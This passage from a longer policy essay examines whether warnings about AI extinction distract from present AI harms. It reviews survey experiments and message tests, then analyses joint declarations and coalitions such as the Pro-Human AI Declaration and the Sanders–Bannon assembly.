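Price makes a good case against dismissing catastrophic risk, but a low bar for taking a risk seriously doesn't determine how much time or money it should get. Present harms also meet that bar, since they are certain to occur. Price wants people to care about both, and recommends a joined-up approach because time and money are limited. But the distraction argument is about whether officials who worry about extinction actually neglect everything else, and a recommendation can't settle that. *Nature*'s editors could have been right that they do, even if the editors were wrong to dismiss extinction.

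### Three experiments on the public

The most direct test of the argument is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part more than once.

| Study | Date | Participants |
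|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

In each study, three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. The first group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the second only about its immediate harms to society, and the third only about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in the writing would not affect the answers.

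In Study 1, participants rated how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this "capability" question combined a harm's probability with its severity, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely the harm was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three questions. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines on the average rating. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce an effect this large, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

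| What participants rated | Scale | Study | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | <0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | <0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
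| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people more worried about existential harm but generally did not make them less worried about immediate harm. In Study 1, they raised the rating for immediate harm too. Participants in Study 3 rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, and thought the two would have a similar impact.

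The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants in that study rated the impact of immediate harms lower, but the headlines also seem to have made those harms look more likely. If someone had rated both likelihood and impact at 7, the product of the two, a crude measure of concern, would go from 49 to about 48 (7.36 × 6.58).

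Study 3 did not reproduce the fall, but it did not rule out a small one. Its reported *p*-value implies that the true effect on perceived impact was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 points. The simple average of the two studies' estimates is still slightly negative, at about −0.16 on a ten-point scale. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large distraction effect on people who read a few headlines, but weaker evidence against a small one.

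The experiments are also limited as a test of attention. Participants answered right after reading, whereas critics are concerned about years of news coverage. The rating scales also didn't make participants choose between harms. As with the severity ratings in the Delphi study, someone could give every harm a 10. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank harms or sign a petition, but their article tests the distraction argument only with the three kinds of rating.

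A participant in an introductory course on AI safety tried a simpler method with 82 students, asking some about AI safety first and others about AI bias first. Those asked about safety first were no less concerned about bias and somewhat more supportive of policies against it. Asking about bias first did not reduce concern about safety either. Students who worried more about one also tended to worry more about the other, with a correlation of 0.28.

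This survey adds very little to the larger experiments. If each half had 41 people, the survey would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Only one of the several effects of question order was statistically significant. The student also presented the results as a reason to regard the two communities as allies. Student respondents are not typical of the public or of policymakers.

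### The opposite worry

Safety researchers worry about the reverse, that a public occupied with jobs, chatbots and electricity bills will have no interest left for catastrophic risks. Hoes and Gilardi's design could also test this, because one group read only about immediate harms, but their regressions concern the existential headlines. Their data are public, so someone could run the comparison. Most of the other evidence comes from message tests, which campaigners use to find out what arguments make people act.

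In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

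Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while people tended to reject those about inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk scoring lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

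This kind of test can't show whether one concern crowds out another, because it only measures how the messages compare with each other. Each question produces one winner and one loser. If a message's score is its wins minus its losses, the scores add up to zero, so existential risk can only gain if something else falls. A participant who found all 18 messages alarming could give the same answers as one who found them all dull.

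The survey behind the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) asked about worry instead. It covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. About 60 percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues report that various polls have also found about 60 percent concerned about loss of control. People seem to worry about catastrophe about as often as they worry about relationships or jobs, but find it a less compelling reason to act.

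### A British trial and its funders

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in 2026. It tested 11 arguments, including ones about algorithmic bias, surveillance and superintelligence. In Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), the Lab reported that environmental damage made people most willing to act and extinction least willing. Relative to a score of 100 for environmental damage, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Anger was the emotion most closely associated with action, but the Lab did not randomise anger, so people who were already inclined to act may simply have been angrier.

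The two tests gave different results for jobs, partly because Trippenbach and colleagues did not include the environment among their themes. The tests also used different methods in different countries. Extinction came last in both, which makes that result more reliable than the order of the other themes. A single message can still distort a ranking. In the American test, a message about an AI therapist who made someone doubt reality did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health. The other two messages on that theme averaged about zero.

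The organisations behind these tests have interests in the results. Trippenbach and Scala worked for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants to make responsible AI a public priority, and their co-authors worked for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Social Change Lab had asked for 52,750 dollars for its research in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request on the crowdfunding site Manifund. The request promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately and listed the Climate Emergency Fund among the Lab's recent general funders. According to Waging Nonviolence, that fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. A finding that the environment mobilises people best suits a climate funder, but the Lab had also promised to help safety campaigners, so it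 had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last.

### Why extinction does badly

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers outside their own experience. Their message test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. They discuss a case that challenges their theory, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion by showing a nuclear war. They reply that many viewers remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This reply supports the explanation based on personal experience, but the film counts against the one based on avoiding thoughts of death, since its viewers had to think about death too.

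Another message test suggests that vividness matters as well as the subject. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling story described an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was hypothetical and set in the future, while the others came from news reports. If this result holds up, a campaigner could make a message about catastrophic risk more persuasive without changing the subject to jobs.

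Warnings about extinction can also persuade people who choose to hear them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. After the event, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 percent. People who attend such an event are unlikely to be typical, and the survey had no control group.

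### Using one risk to build support for another

Trippenbach and colleagues still want campaigners to keep catastrophe in mind. They expect people who mobilise over jobs and children to make AI a more important political issue, and so create demand for broader safeguards. They note that internet searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. The timing fits their theory, but the people searching may have wanted rules only for chatbots.

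Their message test didn't measure whether people who respond to a warning about jobs go on to support limits on dangerous AI. Local campaigns against data centres show that people can act on one concern about AI without addressing another. After residents of Zeewolde in the Netherlands resisted a large Meta data centre, Meta abandoned it and the government restricted the biggest centres to two designated places. The residents won, but limiting where data centres are built does nothing about loss of control. A national halt to new data centres might slow the development of advanced AI, though a safety researcher would probably still want existing models to be tested.

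The strategy is also relevant to the legitimacy charge. Trippenbach and colleagues write to the AI safety community as members of it, and recommend emphasising present harms because these move the public. Their six themes did not include algorithmic bias, a central subject of AI ethics. An ethics researcher could reasonably suspect that such an alliance would promote whichever present harms attracted the most signatures. The defence is that a parent who wants safer chatbots gains an ally whatever the ally's motives, and that Trippenbach and colleagues made their reasoning public.

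Public interest in AI seems to have grown since these authors described it as low. In a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. A year later, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. It came ahead of immigration and energy security. The countries and questions differ, so the two surveys don't measure a trend precisely. But if concern about AI is growing overall, attention to its effects on jobs could grow without reducing attention to catastrophic risks.

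### One person's concern and an institution's agenda

Even if Hoes and Gilardi are right about the public, extinction could still crowd out present harms in government. A person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about a wrongful arrest, but a parliamentary committee has limited hearing days and a regulator has limited staff. A committee's agenda can also change without any member changing their mind, because the chair may decide alone what it discusses.

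Suppose that a committee holds 12 hearings a year, with six on present harms from AI, none on catastrophic AI and six on other subjects. The next year it holds three on catastrophic AI. It could do this in several ways:

| Source of the three new hearings | Hearings on present harms | Present harms as a share of AI hearings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the change | 6 | 100% |
| Taken from present harms | 3 | 50% |
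| Taken from other subjects | 6 | 67% |
| Added to the calendar | 6 | 67% |

The share falls in every case, but the committee does less about present harms in only one of them. Critics who cite shares and defenders who cite totals can therefore both be right. The totals can also mislead, because the committee might have held eight hearings on present harms if nobody had raised extinction.

Staff are harder to reassign than hearing days. A specialist in biological weapons can't easily take over an investigation into biased hiring, so cutting one team may do little for the other. But a new priority can affect which specialists an agency recruits for years afterward, even if no one loses a job.

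Politicians have taken the distraction argument seriously. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term security risks it had in mind included cyberattacks, terrorist content, disinformation and images of child abuse, which are different from the discrimination and labour issues that AI ethics researchers usually mean. An institution can therefore dismiss warnings of extinction without adopting those researchers' priorities.

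### The visibility gap

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues apply the distraction argument to institutions. They say that researchers have documented a great deal of harm from current AI, including discrimination, privacy violations and the exploitation of workers, yet prominent international initiatives have overemphasised technical safety and catastrophic risk. They call the result a "visibility gap" between real consequences and speculative risks. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) discuss this argument alongside Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, but treat the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention as a separate question that the experiments do not settle.

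They are right to separate the two, but a gap in visibility does not by itself show that one risk distracts from the other. Governments might have neglected biased software just as much if nobody had mentioned extinction, perhaps because companies lobbied against regulation or because the people harmed had little political influence. Swoboda and colleagues offer another explanation for the emphasis at international meetings, which is that such meetings concentrate on global dangers, much as climate summits prioritize global warming over habitat loss. This may explain a summit's agenda, but it would hardly excuse the same governments if they neglected present harms at home.

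The argument also assumes that risks with more evidence should get more attention. That is sensible for harms that have already happened, but it would leave very little attention for a disaster that can happen only once. Price's rule has the opposite weakness, because a large enough disaster could keep justifying officials' time no matter how little they learned about it. A committee could not use either rule to decide how to divide its 12 hearings.

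### Measuring displacement inside institutions

To measure whether attention to one risk displaces attention to another, researchers would need records of what institutions do, such as hearing minutes, staff time, budgets and investigations. People who don't know the study's purpose could sort each item into present harms, catastrophic risk, both or neither. The study should also cover subjects unrelated to AI, since more attention to one AI risk might mean less attention to those subjects rather than to the other risk. Mentions in speeches would be a poor measure because a speaker can mention a risk without committing any resources to it.

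Comparing the years before and after ChatGPT wouldn't be enough, as ChatGPT increased interest in nearly everything about AI. Researchers need similar institutions that heard more and less about catastrophe over the same period. Suppose that some committees hear from a prominent witness on extinction, and that their time on present harms falls from 100 hours to 90 the following year. Similar committees without the witness increase theirs from 100 to 110. The estimated loss is:

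(90 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −20 hours

A simple before-and-after comparison would have found a loss of only 10 hours. If the witness also added 40 hours on catastrophic risk, relative to the comparison committees, each of those hours displaced half an hour on present harms.

The estimate would be wrong if committees invited the witness because they had already lost interest in present harms. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning legislators' offices to receive a briefing on catastrophic risk, one on present harms, both or neither. They would then count the questions, meetings and draft bills that followed. If offices with both briefings did as much about present harms as offices with only the present-harms briefing, the experiment would have found no displacement. It would also test whether a briefing on present harms reduced work on catastrophic risk.

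In such an experiment, a briefing could reach offices that were not supposed to get it, because legislators talk to each other. Assigning whole legislatures rather than individual offices would reduce this problem but leave far fewer cases to compare. One briefing is also a weak substitute for years of lobbying and news coverage. Even if every office kept working on both subjects, party leaders would decide which bills came to a vote, so researchers would have to track the legislative calendar as well as the offices.

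## Joint declarations: who lent legitimacy to whom

Party leaders and committee chairs notice who is making a demand as well as what the demand is. Since October 2025, people who campaign against catastrophic risk have signed statements and shared platforms with union leaders, clergy, bereaved parents and politicians from the American left and right. The legitimacy charge treats these alliances as an exchange, in which each party joins mainly for standing that the others can lend it. That standing can take several forms:

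- scientific standing, which a prize-winning computer scientist can lend to a politician who warns about losing control of AI;
- popular reach, which a union or a church can lend to a small research institute;
- moral authority, which a parent whose child died after using a chatbot can lend to people who worry mostly about the future;
- cross-party cover, which lets a politician support regulation without seeming to have joined the other side.

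An exchange of this kind can be honest. It becomes a problem when one party uses another's name for a purpose the other rejects. Emily Bender and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" thought the 2023 pause letter had used their names this way. People who sign a joint declaration have at least agreed to appear on it, so critics have to show something else, such as that a signer cares little about the demand itself or that one party gains much more than the rest.

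### A call to ban superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release for the institute, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement doesn't mention bias, labour or surveillance, and signers don't have to spend money or lobby.

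More than 50,000 people signed the call for a superintelligence ban, according to the Center for AI Safety. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Donald Trump's first term, also signed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* singles out Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and one of Trump's earliest supporters, as evidence of concern on the religious right. The press release names none of the four researchers who had rejected the pause letter and none of the company heads who had signed the extinction statement in 2023.

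The signers gave different reasons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, cited the developers' own view that the technology might cause human extinction. Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes fortunes from advertising. He said this was what big technology companies meant by "superintelligence".

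Gordon-Levitt's reason illustrates the definitions charge. A chatbot that grooms children doesn't have to outperform all humans at anything, so a ban on superintelligence as the institute defines it would leave that chatbot on sale. The signers also didn't agree on what they were asking for. The press release announced a call for a prohibition, while Russell said the proposal was neither a ban nor a moratorium in the usual sense, just a requirement for adequate safety measures.

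Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that the statement did not explain how a moratorium would work, though one would be difficult to arrange. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. That is a reasonable defence of a first step, but people who disagree about the word "prohibition" may also disagree about the details.

The institute also appealed to public opinion. Max Tegmark, then its president, said that 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. In the accompanying poll, 5 percent supported the current unregulated development of AI, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 64 percent opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. These were solid majorities, but Tegmark overstated the opposition, apparently by counting everyone outside the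 5 percent as an opponent of the race. His colleague Anthony Aguirre also overstated support for regulation when, as Richardson reports in *Keep the Future Human*, he later told a meeting that 95 percent of both Democrats and Republicans wanted AI regulated.

### The meeting in New Orleans

That meeting produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how about 90 people arrived at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026 without knowing who else was coming. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressive organisers and Trump-supporting commentators. Tegmark had invited them after a trial meeting in Manhattan.

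The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, said that companies' size and funding made their views dominate any conference they attended. This was a change for the institute, whose 2017 principles for AI research had won endorsements from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", as saying that companies talk about destroying humanity to draw attention away from environmental destruction and labour exploitation. This common criticism is weaker when applied to the declaration, because its organisers weren't advertising a product, though they could still be wrong about the danger.

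The participants agreed quickly, and 94 percent of them approved even the least popular principle. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme *War Room*, compared the subject to poison in the water supply, which people of any party would oppose. However, the institute had chosen the participants, and a group that drafts a text together tends to leave out whatever would divide it.

The Future of Life Institute published the declaration on 4 March 2026. Its *New Poll* (2026) lists endorsers including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. AI safety groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI signed, as did organisations that deal mainly with present harms, including Public Citizen, Common Cause and Tech Justice Law. Meredith Whittaker,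 president of the Signal Foundation and a well-known critic of the technology industry, is on the same list as Bannon. The list also includes a travel agency and repeats several names, so its length is not a reliable measure of support.

Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, is not among the signatory organisations. Neither are the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the conservative Heritage Foundation, although the Future of Life Institute lists staff from all three as participants in the January meeting. Their absence isn't necessarily a rejection, since an organisation may send someone to listen, or have rules against joint statements. The campaign group Demand Progress, also on the participant list, described the tensions between AI ethics and AI safety as counterproductive for both, and its education fund signed.

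A declaration can easily gain legitimacy from an organization that never signed it, as a correction to Nguyen's article shows. The institute's information had listed the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, as a signatory, but the actual signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body.

Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, missed the New Orleans meeting but helped with the drafting, and she described the exchange openly. She said her union might have pressed for child safety alone, but it could put only limited pressure on lawmakers. With other unions, religious organisations and allies from the other party, it could make lawmakers nervous. This is a strategic reason for joining, but Weingarten also said that her union and the institute had been on "parallel tracks" for some time without knowing it. If so, she was gaining allies for demands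 she already supported.

Javorsky's account of the meeting further complicates the priority charge. She kept hearing participants say that they would not have the luxury of debating "all of those other issues" unless they got AI right. Someone who fears extinction could mean this literally, but someone who works on wrongful arrests could hear it as another request to wait.

### The declaration, clause by clause

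The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles under five themes, and a preamble that the institute wrote. Signatories agree with the "spirit" of the principles, which is a weak commitment. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, added that the provisions on liability and competition would need more detail before they could become policy.

The table sorts the principles by the harm each would address if a legislature enacted it as written. A principle counts as "both" if it would apply to an injury that deployed AI is already causing and to a future catastrophe.

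| Theme | Mainly present harms | Both | Mainly catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | | Human control; meaningful human control; honesty about capabilities | No superintelligence race; off-switches; no reckless architectures; independent oversight of highly autonomous systems |
| Avoiding concentration of power | Shared prosperity | No monopolies; no corporate welfare; democratic authority over major transitions | No societal lock-in |
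| Protecting the human experience | Family and community bonds; child protection; children's right to grow; chatbot testing; labels on AI content; no deceptive identity; no behavioural addiction | | |
| Human agency and liberty | Liberty; data rights; psychological privacy; no enfeeblement | Trustworthiness | |
| Responsibility of companies | Loyalty to clients and patients | No liability shield; developer liability; personal liability; independent safety standards; no regulatory capture; explanations of failures | |
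| **Total** | **13** | **13** | **5** |

The remaining two, a ban on legal personhood for AI and a call for AI to create "authentic value", fit none of the columns well. Some other placements are debatable. "No enfeeblement", for instance, could also cover the fear that humanity will gradually hand every important decision to machines. But moving a few principles would not change the overall pattern, in which 26 of the 33 would do something about present harms and 18 about catastrophic risk.

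By this count, the organisers did not play down present harms. But the count weights every principle equally, and some demand more than others. A prohibition on superintelligence would change the plans of the largest AI companies, while having to label synthetic images would be a minor burden.

The declaration also leaves out much of what AI ethics studies. None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, biased policing, copyright, environmental damage or the working conditions of people who label training data. The present harms it does cover are mostly from chatbots that mislead, addict or emotionally exploit people, especially children. Independent oversight applies only to highly autonomous systems that people might struggle to control, so it would probably not cover a hiring tool that rejects qualified women. The testing principle covers suicidal thoughts and mental illness but does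 not mention unequal treatment.

According to Richardson, participants did discuss algorithmic decisions about employment and lending, and stronger protection against surveillance. The final text has general principles on privacy and liability that could help someone refused a loan, but none on fair treatment. This may be because progressives and conservatives disagree about anti-discrimination law, but no public record shows whether anyone proposed such a principle or who objected. The declaration covers present harms well but gives little attention to fair treatment, the central subject of AI ethics. Critics who make the priority charge usually miss this distinction.

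Stix and Maas's worry about vague agreements applies to some of the principles more than others. A regulator could enforce the off-switch, the labels on AI content and the right to delete personal data without asking what each signatory meant. "Trustworthiness" would be much harder to enforce, because it requires AI to be free from "perverse private or authoritarian interests", and the signatories would probably disagree about who is authoritarian. The principle that AI must not curtail freedom of speech has the same problem. By September, the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* was displaying the logo of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online hate and misinformation. The center might welcome software that removed certain posts, but some of Bannon's supporters might call it censorship.

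The proposal for personal liability is the most deliberate attempt to join the two agendas. Executives would face criminal penalties if they were responsible for either prohibited systems aimed at children or systems that cause catastrophic harm. A legislature could easily enact one of these provisions without the other.

### From signatures to an organisation

Some of the same people then set up a permanent body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, in 2026. It has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Its five co-founders include Aguirre, from the Future of Life Institute, and Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty. Both organisations sit on the steering committee, along with the Canadian AI institute Mila, the philanthropic Omidyar group and Ergo Impact.

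The members' stated aim is AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair", which lets each of them stress a different adjective. The coalition's five workstreams are more specific, covering policy coordination, the design of alternative AI systems, cooperation among countries other than the United States and China, campaign messages, and markets. None is devoted specifically to discrimination or loss of control, the defining concerns of the two communities.

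The coalition's members include AI Safety Asia, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, founded by the longtime privacy advocate Marc Rotenberg. The membership is broad, but it is mostly policy organisations and lacks the bishops and broadcasters who made the declaration newsworthy. In its workstream on messages, the coalition promises campaigns "proven to move people from concern to action", which a critic could read as an admission that it will promote whichever harms poll best. Supporters could answer that every campaign tests its messages, and that a coalition with staff and a division of labour is at least more than a list of names.

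### Sanders's panel and its critics

In late April 2026, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". There was no text to sign. His guests were Tegmark, the machine learning researcher David Krueger and two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Zeng was more hopeful than Krueger and thought a superintelligence might be compassionate. No union leaders were on the panel, although Sanders had held a press conference about AI with several of them a few weeks earlier.

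Politicians and researchers visibly lent each other legitimacy. Sanders admitted he was not technically qualified to make the warning himself and cited Hinton and Bengio as scientific authorities for it. Tegmark, who had been warning about AI since at least 2014, could now describe a "Bernie to Bannon coalition".

The sharpest criticism came a week later in a podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026). Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, complained that Sanders mentioned labour and data centres only in asides before returning to extinction. Bender thought the speakers had won Sanders over because they seemed to be holding technology companies to account. Both regard superintelligence as imaginary, and Bender said she expected that nobody would ever build it.

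Hanna also made an argument that does not depend on this prediction. She said it matters how people analyse the companies, and asked whether Tegmark would still object to them if they gave up superintelligence and built other kinds of AI. The same few firms could still dominate the economy and weaken democracy. If he would not object, the alliance would end once the companies changed course, with most of Hanna's complaints unresolved. The declaration, which Tegmark had signed two months earlier, partly answers her question, since it opposes monopolies, bailouts and corporate influence over regulators whether or not anyone is building superintelligence. But it does not show how hard Tegmark's institute would fight for those principles if superintelligence were not at issue.

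Nathalie Maréchal, a policy director at Northeastern University, called the alliance between progressives and effective altruists an "enemy of my enemy is my friend" fallacy. In her account, Sanders is right to oppose the technology industry, but progressives wrongly conclude that effective altruists must be their friends because the movement is in conflict with the industry's right wing. She added that effective altruist money for elections, fellowships and think tanks gives people in Washington a motive to accept that conclusion.

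Maréchal had heard progressive colleagues propose allying with safety advocates and guiding them to care about discrimination, because they thought the same policies would address both kinds of risk. She replied that this was impossible because the existential risk is "made up". She dismissed the idea too quickly. If a law makes companies pay for the damage their systems cause, a person harmed by a biased system can use it whether or not extinction is possible, and safety advocates who support the law for another reason still add votes.

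Her objection is stronger as a point about honesty. She would have to tell allies that a civil rights measure reduces a danger she does not believe in, or keep quiet while others told them so. An open trade like the one described earlier would avoid this. But whatever policies the two sides agreed on, she would still be helping to make a belief she considers harmful seem respectable.

### TESCREAL and the authoritarian danger

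Maréchal published a fuller version of her argument, *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy* (2026), on the day the podcast was recorded. It relies on a critique by Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward, in different ways, to technology that transforms or surpasses humanity. Rationalism here means a modern community devoted to better reasoning, and longtermism gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres describe the seven as an overlapping "bundle" with roots in twentieth-century eugenics.

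If they are right, the conflict between effective altruists and accelerationists is a dispute within one movement. Maréchal cites news reports that the 2026 congressional primaries were becoming a proxy war between the two. A progressive who sides with the effective altruists would then be strengthening one branch of a movement that, in her view, treats present harms as acceptable on the way to a machine utopia.

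This history may explain why some people find superintelligence plausible or exciting, but it cannot show that they are wrong about the danger. A claim about whether people could shut down an advanced system is true or false regardless of who first made it. The critique also fits the new coalition less well than it fits the older AI safety community. The declaration's preamble condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. In the launch announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project". Gebru and Torres could have used the same phrase, though they probably don't share Toscano's politics. A critic could still reply that the declaration's organisers have kept longtermist priorities and changed only their vocabulary,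 and Effective Altruism Estonia is among the endorsers.

Maréchal's warning about authoritarian politics is more useful for judging particular demands. She argues that policies defensible in a healthy democracy can become dangerous under a government that persecutes its opponents, and she accuses colleagues who ignore this of appeasement or worse. Her main example is age verification. Parents have good reason to want children kept away from harmful products, but checking everyone's age can require identity documents or facial scans, and a government could buy or seize that data. The declaration does not call for age checks, but a legislature could use them to carry out the declaration's child protection principles. Signatories who agree about protecting children might then disagree about whether to use age checks.

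### Sanders, Bannon and Coxon

On 15 September 2026, the Future of Life Institute brought the "Bernie to Bannon coalition" together at a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the speakers included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then left Anthropic over safety fears. Others included Weingarten, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the archbishop of San Francisco, and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot. Coxon could lend the event an insider's knowledge, and Garcia could lend it a moral authority that forecasts lack.

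Garcia's role shows how the exchange has changed since 2023. The pause letter drew on AI ethics research to support its case about existing systems. At the assembly, much of the testimony about present harms came from parents and unions. The organisers could now show that they cared about harm to living people without AI ethics researchers, which may help explain why so few of those researchers featured in the publicity.

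Speakers at the event did not have to endorse a shared text, and the two main speakers wanted different things. Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that Sanders began with the tens of millions of jobs AI might eliminate and urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American computer chips. The two plans could be compatible if the United States used the chips as leverage in the negotiations, but Bannon might also want to keep China permanently behind.

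They also disagreed about who should act. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) described the assembly as an attempt to make Congress work faster. Bannon told NPR that Congress would take too long and that slowing AI would require executive action. This is close to what Maréchal warned about in May. Someone who fears that the Trump administration is dismantling democracy would not want to give it sole power to decide which AI systems may exist. By lending his reputation to the event, Sanders inevitably made it easier for Bannon to present a demand for presidential power as part of a cross-party cause.

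Weingarten and Garcia had aims of their own. Weingarten hoped that Democratic politicians would promise to make safety as important as innovation, and cited an agreement with Microsoft to protect students' data. Garcia wanted Congress to protect children from social media as well as AI. She ruled out accepting a bad AI law in return for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act, saying that parents "don't trade lives". An ally who says this publicly is hard to split from the alliance with a separate deal, but may also refuse a compromise that the other members want.

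### What a surprising signature is worth

Organisers have a serious argument for seeking a wide range of signers, which is that unlikely allies would not normally sign something they thought was nonsense. The Center for AI Safety noted that critics used to dismiss worries about superintelligence because they lacked mainstream scientific and public support, and argued that the variety of signers in October 2025 showed that opinion was changing.

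An invented example shows how much it could matter who signs. Suppose a safety researcher signs 90 percent of well-founded appeals about AI risk and 60 percent of badly founded ones. The researcher's signature then multiplies the odds that an appeal is well founded by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If a politician who normally opposes regulation signs 10 percent of well-founded appeals and 1 percent of badly founded ones, the politician's signature multiplies those odds by 10.

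The legitimacy charge is an objection to the second calculation. If the politician signs whatever embarrasses a rival, and so signs 10 percent of both kinds of appeal, the multiplier falls to 1 and the signature is no evidence of the appeal's quality. Signatures are also weaker evidence when they are not independent. Bannon, Rice, Moore and Bengio signed both of the institute's texts, so the second list partly repeats the first. Some people probably signed because they saw a name they trusted, and one organiser recruited many of them.

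A signature can be good evidence on one question and not on another. Bannon's is fairly good evidence that concern about AI crosses party lines, but his opinion adds little to what Hinton and Bengio know about machine learning. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures add nothing to what a teacher knows about children. Readers who treat the whole list as an expert verdict on every clause give the declaration a legitimacy that no signer could have provided alone.

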